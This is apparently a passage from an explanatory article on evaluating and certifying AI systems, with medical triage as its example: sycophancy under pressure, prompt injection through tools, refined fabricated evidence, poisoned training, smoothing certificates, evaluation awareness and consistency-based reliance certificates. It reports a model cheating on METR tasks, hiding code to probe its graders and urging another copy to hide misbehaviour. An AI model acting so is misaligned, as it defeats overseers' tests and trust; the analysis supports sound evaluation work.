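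The Pander Score covers only a single exchange. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) tests how models respond to pressure after a first answer. The researchers asked five models 100 questions about topics such as break-ups, careers and investments, with answers given on a five-point scale from "yes" to "no". A follow-up message then applied one of seven kinds of pressure. When the user said they didn't want to act and asked the model to agree, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat moved towards "no" more than 70% of the time. Another model, o4-mini, mostly kept its answers.

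Not all of these shifts are sycophancy, because the questions have no answer key and a person's reluctance to have a child is good evidence about whether they should. Some of the shifts also had nothing to do with the user's opinion. A demand for a clear decision, which favours neither answer, moved Claude 3.5 Haiku towards "no" about 40% of the time. A tester who studies follow-up pressure therefore needs a control in which the second message only repeats the question. All five models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

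### Corrections that readers miss

A model can disagree with a user so gently that the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on 2,685 false statements in five languages, made from the wrong options in a multiple-choice exam. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or academic papers about it. The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies to these indirect requests. In 29.4% of the replies, they mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the agreeable part first.

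Models objected less to a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. Trusting the textbook more would be sensible for a model with no other information, because textbooks are more often right. It is harder to justify when the same model can tell that the statement is false if asked directly.

The researchers then had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback and 46.7% of the time after explicit refutation. Chinese speakers' ratings fell significantly only after replies that affirmed first and then pushed back indirectly.

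Length probably contributed, since the models' replies to indirect requests averaged about 47 lines and the pushback took up two or three. The participants were paid online workers, and a nurse with a patient on the phone might read more carefully or have less time. Either way, a tester who gives credit for a correction anywhere in a reply will overstate how well the system protects its users. It would be better to grade the advice a typical reader takes away.

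### A companion's remark in medical triage

A hint can also come from a third person. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, half of the prompts included a remark from a relative or friend. Half of the cases were borderline, meaning physicians considered two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable. In these cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio, 11.7, comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

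The abstract presents this as the effect of people minimising symptoms, but according to the methods section, the remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and the published result combines the two. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and the 40 appear to include the eight that occurred without any remark. The paper therefore supports the narrower claim that a companion's remark can change a borderline recommendation, but doesn't establish how much a minimising remark delays care.

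Most of these shifts may also have been harmless. Weak evidence can reasonably change a recommendation when the case is close, and 30 of the 32 recommendations that shifted after a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear cases, the remarks had no significant effect.

Claude Opus 4.6 may be more vulnerable to a companion's opinion. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) reran the study's published prompts for asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, using the versions with symptoms but no test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 16 versions of each case. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7 versions of the asthma case and 9 of the ketoacidosis case, and its answers varied most when the prompt included a companion's remark. The remark shouldn't have mattered, because both cases are clear emergencies.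 Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is.

### Whether real users ask like this

Critics can object that testers provoke these failures with questions real users wouldn't ask. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the ChatGPT Health study didn't reflect typical use, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*. Fraile Navarro and colleagues raise a similar objection to the study's prompts, which required one of four letters as an answer and told the system to choose even if it would normally ask a clarifying question. When they gave three models an asthma case in this format, the models picked the right letter in 0% to 24% of runs. The same models recommended emergency care in every run when they could answer in their own words.

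This is strong evidence that the study's rate of missed emergencies depends on its format. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because language models also wrote the patient-style messages that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used for comparison. The experiments in this section all use prompts that researchers or models wrote, so they measure how a hint affects an answer but not how often users give one in real conversations.

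A hospital could count the hints in its own recorded calls and weight the three arms accordingly. With the pliable system above and a nurse who is right 60% of the time, accuracy falls by about 5 points on calls where she gives her opinion. Overall accuracy therefore falls by half a point if she does so in one call in ten, and by 2.4 points if she does so in half of them.

The average may still understate the danger, because when a nurse gives a wrong hint, the system is right only 55% of the time, however rare such hints are. If families tend to play down emergencies more than minor complaints, wrong hints will be most common in emergencies, where they do the most harm. The hospital should therefore count wrong hints separately for emergencies.

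### Resisting true corrections

A developer could close the gap between the arms by training a model to keep its answer whenever a user objects. If the users in the training examples are always wrong, a model that ignores every objection will score perfectly, and it won't learn to distinguish a bare opinion from a good reason. Suppose the system says a caller can wait, and the nurse replies that the caller has just measured her blood ketones and they are dangerously high. A system trained this way might repeat that the caller can wait.

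Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test, since it might ignore new evidence as readily as opinions. *Pushback in a Haystack* offers some indirect evidence of a tradeoff. Its researchers started each reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. The models then objected to more false statements, and in English some objected as often as when asked directly whether the statement was true. But some of the increase came with more objections to true statements. The researchers changed the start of the reply and not the training, so the experiment doesn't show how large the tradeoff would be for a trained model.

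The three-arm test can miss stubbornness. A stubborn system might score 85% in all three arms, which looks like perfect resistance to suggestion, but it also stays wrong in 15% of cases when the user suggests the right answer. That may be reasonable if the user is only guessing, so the tester needs cases in which the user gives a good reason for the suggestion.

One way to do this is to take the cases that the system got wrong and have the user supply a test result that settles the matter. The tester also takes the cases it got right and has the user object without giving a reason. These figures are invented too:

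| | Keeps a right answer after a bare objection | Corrects a wrong answer after a decisive test result |
|---|---|---|
| Pliable system | 55% | 98% |
| Stubborn system | 99% | 30% |
| Discerning system | 96% | 95% |

The test results have to be genuine, since a user who invents one to deceive the system poses a different problem. The tester should include some that are irrelevant to the case, such as a normal eye test. A system that changes a right answer after seeing one of those is yielding to anything that looks like evidence.

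## Hostile inputs and systems that recognise a test

A caller who wants to see a doctor tonight could invent a dangerous ketone reading, and a system that responds properly to decisive test results would act on it. This is *adversarial elicitation*, which means choosing inputs to produce a wrong or harmful output. The attacker can also be someone other than the caller. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* describes attacks that reach a model through a compromised plug-in or search tool without the user's knowledge, so an honest nurse could pass on a hostile input she has never seen.

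### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

Suppose a triage system fails on one input in a thousand. A test of 1,000 random inputs will find no failures 37% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A longer test would give a better estimate of the error rate, but that rate applies to callers who aren't trying to make the system fail. An opponent who finds one failing input can get a 100% error rate by using it every time.

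Searching for a failure is also easier than ruling one out. By the zero-failure formula, claiming an error rate "under 0.1%" requires 2,995 test cases without a failure. If the rate is exactly 0.1%, an opponent who tries 2,995 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding a failure. The tester has to pay doctors to mark every answer, while the opponent only has to notice the one they want.

An *average-case* guarantee limits how often a system errs on inputs like those in the test, while a *worst-case* guarantee covers every input in a stated set, including any that an opponent would choose. A certificate based on random cases does not hold against anyone who can choose the inputs and keep trying. It can still hold for a hospital line where nurses enter the symptoms, provided the certificate's context of use excludes everyone else.

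Sometimes an institution can make the set of inputs small enough to test completely. If the nurse fills in a form with 12 yes-or-no questions, there are only 4,096 possible inputs. If three doctors each spent five minutes on every one, marking them all would take 1,024 hours in total. If the hospital also fixed the model version and turned off the randomness, it would know the system's answer to every possible form. A caller could still lie about her symptoms, but clever phrasing would not help her. Free text allows far too many inputs for this approach.

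### Evidence that somebody has fabricated

False evidence is harder to guard against than a false opinion, because a good system should respond to evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested how language models respond to fabricated evidence. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles in eight fields, including health and sport, into 4,800 false claims, from overt falsehoods to subtle distortions. GPT-4.1 then drafted supporting evidence and, over several rounds, checked it for conflicts with well-known facts and rewrote it to remove them.

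Each tested model rated its belief in the claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are GPT-5's average ratings:

| Evidence supplied with the claim | Overt falsehoods | Subtle distortions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| First drafts | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| After one round of rewriting | 2.39 | 3.57 |
| After three rounds | 2.86 | 3.91 |

The first drafts made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical of the subtle distortions, so a tester who tried only crude fakes would have concluded that it was resistant. Across all the models, refined evidence raised belief by an average of 93.0%. That percentage depends partly on the scale, which starts at 1 instead of 0, but GPT-5's rise on the subtle distortions still covers about half of the available range. Reasoning at length didn't protect Qwen-turbo, the only model the researchers ran both with and without it. Its belief score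 for the subtle distortions was 4.05 when it reasoned first and 3.36 when it didn't. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models attend more to whether the evidence is coherent than to whether it is true.

The researchers also put 800 requests for advice to GPT-5, such as whether to get vaccinated, and 29% of its suggestions changed after it saw the fabricated evidence. For Qwen2.5-72B, 37.6% changed. The paper's introduction describes the 29% as shifts from cautious to riskier advice, but its fuller account says only that such shifts were frequent. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between runs.

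It is debatable whether the models acted unreasonably. Human experts rated 89.5% of the fabricated evidence as credible, and a careful reader who couldn't check it might have believed it too. Either way, the nurse gets bad advice, so a certificate covers only evidence from sources the hospital controls, such as its own laboratory, unless the tester has included refined fakes.

Wan and colleagues also tried a defence in which a second model writes a warning about what the evidence seems designed to make the reader believe. With warnings from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's belief in the subtle distortions fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above its level of 1.94 without evidence. GPT-4.1 had also written the fakes, and warnings from other models worked less well, leaving belief at 3.37 or 3.51. A hospital would also have to check that such warnings don't lower the system's belief in genuine laboratory results.

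### False details in medical records

A false detail can enter a prompt by accident as well as through an attack. A doctor may mistype the name of a test, and a system that invents a meaning for the result will mislead whoever reads its answer. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient descriptions, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail. Failure rates for the six models ranged from 50% to 82% across the prompting methods.

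A cautionary instruction reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, improved from 53% to 23%. Removing the randomness made no significant difference. All six models are now old. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classes the study as unlike real-world use because it misrepresents facts on purpose. That is a good reason not to read 66% as an error rate for ordinary notes, but a weaker objection to testing what happens when a note contains a falsehood.

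In a larger study, Omar's group varied the kind of document that carried the falsehood. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that mistakes in realistic discharge notes misled 20 models more often than mistakes in social media conversations did. Trusting discharge notes more lowers the average error rate if they are usually more accurate, but it also makes them the better kind of document for an opponent to forge.

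The harm depends on which detail a system invents. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. Any substantive account of a non-existent treatment must be unsupported, so a grader needs no further answer key for those questions. Allaf and Ozcan then sorted errors by severity, because an invented treatment protocol could change what a clinician does, while an invented citation might not. A tester could do the same for triage by separately counting inventions that would change the urgency. If the rate of such inventions is high, the certificate should cover only records that somebody has checked.

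False information can also enter a model during training. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then asked the models about each capital directly and had them play a guessing game. In the game, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight cities.

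After 1,000 false statements per fact, all eight models preferred the false capital almost every time when asked directly. In the game, they led the program to it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. The opposite mismatch, where a model prefers the true capital when asked directly but leads the program to the false one, matters more for a certifier. With half as many false statements, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one in the smaller model, and 12 of 18 in the other. Two truthfully trained versions of each model differed in this way on only about 3 and 1.5 decisions, respectively.

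The experiment shows that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. It used small models and large amounts of false information, so it doesn't show how common this problem is in commercial systems. A system that correctly lists the signs of ketoacidosis may still tell a caller who has them to wait, so a certificate based only on factual questions should cover only factual answers.

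### What a worst-case certificate can promise

One way to test a system is to hire people to attack it. If they succeed, any claim that the system resists all such attacks is false, but even if they fail, a better attacker may still succeed. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the non-random defences tested stopped almost no attacks once the search for failures was strong enough. Defences that randomly altered the input seemed to do much better, but the researchers think the randomness may have hidden failures from the search without removing them.

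A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. *Randomised smoothing* can provide one for large systems. To classify an image, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to the brightness values of each and classifies them all. It returns the most common class, or abstains if the vote is too close. Other researchers proposed the method and proved looser guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the largest guarantee it can give for image classifiers, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

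Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A the probability of the winning class under noise and *p*_B that of the runner-up. The vote can't change if an opponent moves the image by a distance of less than

*R* = (*σ*/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. *R* is the *certified radius*. If *σ* is 0.5 and the winner gets 99% of the votes against 1%, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If the vote is 80% to 20%, the radius is only 0.42. An opponent limited to a distance of 1 could change 100 pixels by about a tenth of the full brightness range each.

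The guarantee works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. With two classes, the worst possible classifier is one whose boundary runs at right angles to the move. Even then, after a move of distance *d* the winner keeps a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/*σ*).

In the 99% example, this is 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1. It falls to 50% at the certified radius, and beyond that the other class could be more likely. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies even to programs too large to analyse.

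The software can't compute *p*_A exactly, so it estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to keep the chance of issuing a false radius at 0.1% or below. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. With the noise level best suited to a radius of 0.5, their system classified 67% of a standard set of photographs correctly, and 49% were both classified correctly and certified to that radius. At a radius of 3, the highest share both correct and certified was 12%, and the extra noise reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%.

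A certified radius guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. For example, a triage system that told everyone to wait would have an infinite radius. An opponent may also be able to make the software abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. On a hospital line, an abstention would send the caller to a doctor, which is safe for her but could overwhelm the doctors if many people forced abstentions.

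### Why a radius rarely matches a meaning

Words have no brightness values to blur, so researchers smooth text by randomly deleting or replacing some of the words. They measure the distance between two texts in edits, which *AdaptDel* (2025) defines as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A certificate covers every text within a stated number of edits of the original, and that number tends to be small. Chen and colleagues certified a GPT-4o-based detector of harmful requests to an average of 2.02 substituted tokens (words or fragments of words).

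A certificate that covers any two edits includes some changes that reverse the meaning and misses some rewordings that preserve it. Adding "not" to "she is vomiting" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, so the triage advice should be allowed to change. A relative who says "she can't keep anything down and she's panting" means much the same as a nurse who types "vomiting, breathing fast", but the two phrasings are many edits apart. *CERT-ED* (2024), which also certifies text by edits, acknowledges that attackers may make many edits and that in some tasks a few edits can change the meaning.

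Another approach restricts the set of rewordings to synonym substitutions. *CluCERT* (2025) chooses the synonyms using a dictionary of word relations and a numerical measure of similarity. This reflects meaning better than counting edits, but it leaves out rewordings that change word order or add a sentence. Near-synonyms can also differ medically, as "breathing fast" and "short of breath" do. Smoothing could itself make a triage system's answers worse, because it might delete a word such as "diabetic".

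These methods limit a certificate to a set of inputs that is easy to define mathematically but hard to recognise in practice. A nurse can't tell whether a caller's phrasing is within two edits of a certified one. The certificate is more useful for an automatic filter, which can compute the certified radius for each message and send doubtful messages to a person.

### Systems that behave differently in a test

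Every method so far assumes that a system treats a test case as it would the same case in use. *Evaluation awareness* is a system's recognition that its input is a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Researchers usually measure it by looking for remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning, so they miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

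A system that recognises a test may still answer as it would in use, but if recognition changes its answers, a clean result is weaker evidence. Suppose a system recognises a random 20.6% of test cases and never errs on those. Only 237 of 299 clean cases then count as evidence, and the error rate they can rule out rises from 1% to about 1.3%. If it recognises 90% of the cases, the limit rises to 10%, and if it recognises all of them, the test provides no evidence about its error rate in use. These figures may understate the problem, because the most dangerous cases may be the easiest for a system to recognise.

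A system can behave differently in tests and in use without intending to deceive. Training may have taught it to answer exam questions differently from questions asked by worried relatives, and a written case with four lettered options looks like an exam question. Testers can reduce the difference by running the system silently on live calls while doctors make the decisions. If 50 callers in 1,000 have an emergency, about 300 calls would provide the 15 emergencies needed for the nurse's 99% threshold. Evaluation awareness alone lowers confidence in a certificate, but evidence that the system behaves worse outside tests voids it.

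In June 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had shown substantial awareness of its situation and had reasoned about the test environment, though METR published no rate. The model's cheating also included hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
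|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row and only the rule for scoring cheating differs. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model delivers legitimate work, which is what most users need. This rule may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It overstates legitimate performance if METR missed any cheating. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can obtain a passing grade by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

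METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the task and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result may also be partly an artefact of that wording. A certificate that gave any of these horizons without the scoring rule would be meaningless. Even with the rule, an interval from 5 to 40 hours would support only a low-confidence claim. The tester should fix the rule, like the size of the test, before seeing the results.

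METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. It would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A clean result from such a model could mean that it behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour well, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't show which. METR says that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

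## Certifying a single recommendation when no answer key exists

A hospital can test a triage system on cases that doctors have graded, but many recommendations have no answer key. A manager who hires one of two candidates doesn't see how the other would have performed. Sometimes the right answer comes too late, as when a triage nurse learns whether a caller could safely wait only after the caller has waited. Someone who can't check a recommendation independently can still question the system further and see whether its answer changes.

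### Asking the same question again

The simplest method is *repeated sampling*. The user asks the system the same question many times, in separate conversations, and counts how often the answer is the same. If the system answers "laptop" in 48 of 50 runs, its agreement is 96%. The reasoning is that a system with no grounds for an answer will guess differently each time. But a system can repeat an answer because its training text contained a common misconception, or because it tends to pick the first option.

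In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested the method on questions with known answers. Members of a graduate computing course asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice problems, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Higher agreement was associated with more correct answers in every comparison, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

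The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. On GPQA it reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and its high-agreement answers to the same questions were wrong 36% of the time. The larger model's greater consistency therefore made its agreement a worse guide to correctness.

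These models are old, but newer ones that reason before they answer may share the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. So even if reasoning improves accuracy, it makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch by asking again.

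### The reliance certificate

Repetition also can't show how far a recommendation extends, because the question never changes. In September 2026, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, proposed a *reliance certificate* that varies the question as well. Its purpose is to estimate a recommendation's *epistemic warrant*, the range of circumstances in which there is support for relying on it. They distinguish four categories, according to whether the support extends to narrower versions of the question (*refinements*) and to broader or related ones (*extensions*):

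| Category | Support for the question as asked | Support in every reasonable refinement | Support in every reasonable extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | No | | |
| Conditional Warrant | Yes | No | |
| Basic Warrant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong Warrant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The idea comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Alvin Plantinga used "warrant" for the quality that, in sufficient degree, turns a true belief into knowledge. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson hold that to count as knowledge, a belief must be *safe*, meaning it could not easily have been false. If someone happens to look at a stopped clock showing noon when it is noon, their belief about the time is true but not safe, because a glance ten minutes later would have produced a false one. Keith DeRose made this a matter of degree. A believer's position is stronger the further circumstances could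 differ from the actual ones with the belief still matching the truth. Vardi and Sedoc apply this idea to recommendations, so that warrant grows with the range of reasonable variations over which a recommendation keeps its support.

They leave "support" and "reasonable" undefined, much as these philosophers leave "nearby circumstances" undefined. But they insist that whoever chooses the variations must decide which are reasonable without considering whether the recommendation survives them. Otherwise a certifier could dismiss a variation as unreasonable just because the recommendation didn't survive it.

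In philosophy, a safe belief stays true when circumstances change slightly, but a tester without an answer key can observe only whether a recommendation stays the same. The stopped clock would pass that test because its reading never changes. Vardi and Sedoc accept that nobody can observe warrant directly, and present the certificate as evidence about it from one model's behaviour.

### One question through four tiers

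One of their examples is the question "Is a laptop or a tablet preferable for college students?" Suppose the model recommends a laptop. The procedure then sends it about 30 *probes* in four tiers. Probes are repeated or altered versions of the question. The outcomes described here and some of the variations are invented.

| Tier | Number of probes | Example | Category if the preference reverses |
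|---|---|---|---|
| T0: repetition | 10 | The same question again | No Warrant |
| T1: same decision, different form | 4.2 on average | "Is a tablet or a laptop preferable…?" | No Warrant |
| T2: narrower context | 8 | Engineering students, art students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3: broader or related context | 8 | All students, high-school students | Basic Warrant |

At T0, the tester turns the randomness on and asks the same question ten more times. If any of the answers is "tablet", the recommendation gets No Warrant, regardless of later results. Suppose all ten answers are "laptop".

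T1 changes the form of the question but not the decision. A second language model writes these probes by swapping the options, replacing a word with a close synonym, or asking which device is *worse*. A model that first chose "laptop" should answer "tablet" to that last question, and if it says "laptop" again, it has reversed its preference. One probe both swaps the options and asks which device is worse. Suppose the model again prefers the laptop.

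At T2, the model recommends a laptop for engineering students but a tablet for art students, who may want to draw on the screen. The recommendation therefore gets Conditional Warrant. It has support for college students in general, but a buyer should first find out what the student studies.

If the model had preferred the laptop for all eight narrower groups, T3 would have determined the category. If the model had then switched to the tablet for high-school students, the recommendation would have received Basic Warrant. That switch would not affect the advice about college students, but a parent would have reason not to apply it to a younger child. If the model's preference had not reversed at any tier, the recommendation would have received Strong Warrant.

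The tester assigns the category from the earliest failure, so good results in a later tier can't make up for a reversal in an earlier one. The certificate also lists the number of probes and reversals in each tier. For the laptop, it might list no reversals in 10 repetitions or 4 changes of form, one in 8 narrower contexts, and two in 8 broader or related ones. A buyer would learn more from seeing those probes than from the category "Conditional".

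A reversal isn't always a fault in the model. The laptop may be worse for art students, in which case a model that recommended it to everyone would give poorer advice. Vardi and Sedoc make the same point about T0, arguing that when a model wavers between two nearly equal options, the wavering shows that it has no strong basis for preferring either.

### How Vardi and Sedoc tested it

The researchers wrote 100 two-option questions on 22 topics taken from records of real chatbot conversations, and ran the certificate on seven models. The number of recommendations rated No Warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The number rated Strong Warrant ranged from 9 for GPT-4.1-nano to 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same question can therefore receive different ratings depending on which model answers it.

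Eighteen people checked 24 of the probes by comparing them with the original questions. For 23 of the probes, most participants agreed that the probe was narrower than the original question, broader, equally broad or related, as its tier required.

A more demanding check used 40 further questions in ten sets of four, with one question in each set meant to represent each category. Experts wrote five of the sets, and Vardi and Sedoc wrote the other five and had experts review them. The certificates of the six models tested exactly matched the intended category on 30% (GPT-4.1-nano) to 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of the questions. Giving every question the same category would have scored 25%, so the lowest result is little better than no test. GPT-4.1-nano came close to doing this, assigning No Warrant to 36 of the 40 questions.

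In all six models, the average category rose or stayed the same from each intended level to the next, and the upward trend was statistically significant in five. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Strong Warrant to all ten questions that the experts had put in that category. The experts had also named the better option for 30 of the questions, and every model recommendation on these that earned more than No Warrant agreed with the experts. This is the study's most direct evidence that a good certificate goes with good advice, but the sample is small. Even if all 30 questions had earned a certificate from some model, finding no disagreements would rule out only error rates above about 10%.

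The main check on the 100 questions used human agreement. About 21 people answered each question, and Vardi and Sedoc measured consensus as

*c* = |*n*₁ − *n*₂| / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers choosing each option. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1. They expected recommendations with more warrant to attract more agreement, because people picture different cases when they read a question. If the laptop is better for every sort of student, it doesn't matter that one person is thinking of an engineer and another of an artist.

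The correlation between warrant and consensus was positive for all seven models. It was significant for six, ranging from 0.369 to 0.585, but not for Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 0.145. The correlation persisted after an adjustment for how long people took to answer, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain it. It also persisted when a different language model wrote the probes.

Reversals at T1 were associated with lower consensus in all seven models. Reversals at T0 showed no significant link for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study. For those two models, changing the question's form was more informative than repeating it. T3 added nothing significant once the results of the earlier tiers were known, though few recommendations got far enough for it to matter.

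However, human agreement can't settle a factual question. Asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, people split 14 to 8. They split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses energy more efficiently per person, yet both Claude models' recommendations on that question earned Strong Warrant. Language models also learn from what people write, so a popular misconception could produce both high consensus and a strong certificate. Vardi and Sedoc treat consensus as separate from warrant, and they expected the two to be related, but imperfectly.

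The certificate captures information that a model's stated confidence misses. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini both gave 100% confidence, but both reversed their answers at T0 and again at T1, so their recommendations got No Warrant. Perhaps the question is too vague, since a full house and a larger income are different kinds of success. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave only 45% confidence on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but passed every tier. Across the 100 questions, the category helped predict human consensus beyond stated confidence alone in five of the seven models, with GPT-5.6 Sol one of the two exceptions.

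### Adding a sentence that shouldn't matter

A month before the reliance certificate appeared, *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) proposed a measure called Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. It leaves the question unchanged but puts a sentence before it that is on the same topic and neither helps nor hinders the answer. For example, before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, the model reads that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend. The paper compares this to cross-examination, in which a credible witness gives the same account when a lawyer approaches it from another angle.

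For each question, they collected 30 answers to the original and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then compared the two sets. For answers from a fixed list, let *p*ₐ be the share of original runs that gave answer *a*, and *q*ₐ the share among the altered ones. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the score is

C3 = 1 − ½ Σ (*p*ₐ − *q*ₐ)²,

where the sum runs over all the answers. If a system says "laptop" in 90% of the original runs and 60% of the altered ones, "tablet" rises from 10% to 40%. The two differences are both 0.3 in size, the sum of squares is 0.18, and C3 is 0.91. A complete switch from one answer to the other gives 0. For essays or code, the calculation replaces exact matches with a measure of how similar two answers are.

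C3 can be a perfect 1 even when the recommendation is a coin toss. If a system recommends "laptop" in half of the runs both with and without the added sentence, C3 is 1 because the sentence hasn't shifted the answers. A certifier would therefore also have to check how much the answers vary. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues tried an alternative that measures how often an answer to the original prompt matches an answer to the altered one, which gives 0.5 in this example. It did about as well as the main version on the one benchmark where they compared the two.

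They tested C3 on questions with known answers, using 16 models. The table gives each measure's AUROC for separating questions a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong (0.5 is chance).

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Biographies | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
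| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 ranks first in every row, and stated confidence is close to useless throughout. But C3's gain over plain repetition is never more than 0.08, and on biographies it is only 0.015. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repetition, which Wu and colleagues attribute to rewordings that accidentally changed the meaning.

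On school statistics, none of the methods works well. The average of 0.597 covers a wide range across models, from 0.493 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.793 for the largest Llama model. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions in this benchmark that models answered wrongly but very consistently, and they suggest that certain statistical ideas trigger shared misconceptions. A measure of stability rates these wrong answers highly because they are consistent.

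The added sentences seem to have been neutral overall. In a check on the statistics questions with 26 models, they did not systematically change the number of right answers, though Wu and colleagues don't claim that every sentence was harmless. On the short factual questions, random snippets of web text gave an AUROC of 0.801, not far below the 0.823 from purpose-written sentences. Neutral sentences might be harder to find in triage. For example, a remark about this winter's flu is on topic, but it could properly affect how a doctor interprets a fever.

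### What a pass is worth

The reliance certificate, C3 and repeated sampling all rest on the premise that a stable answer is more likely to have something behind it. Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should add. Suppose 80% of a system's outputs are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones pass a stability test. Of 1,000 outputs, 720 are right and pass, and 60 are wrong and pass. The chance that an output is right, given that it passed, is

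720 / (720 + 60) ≈ 92%.

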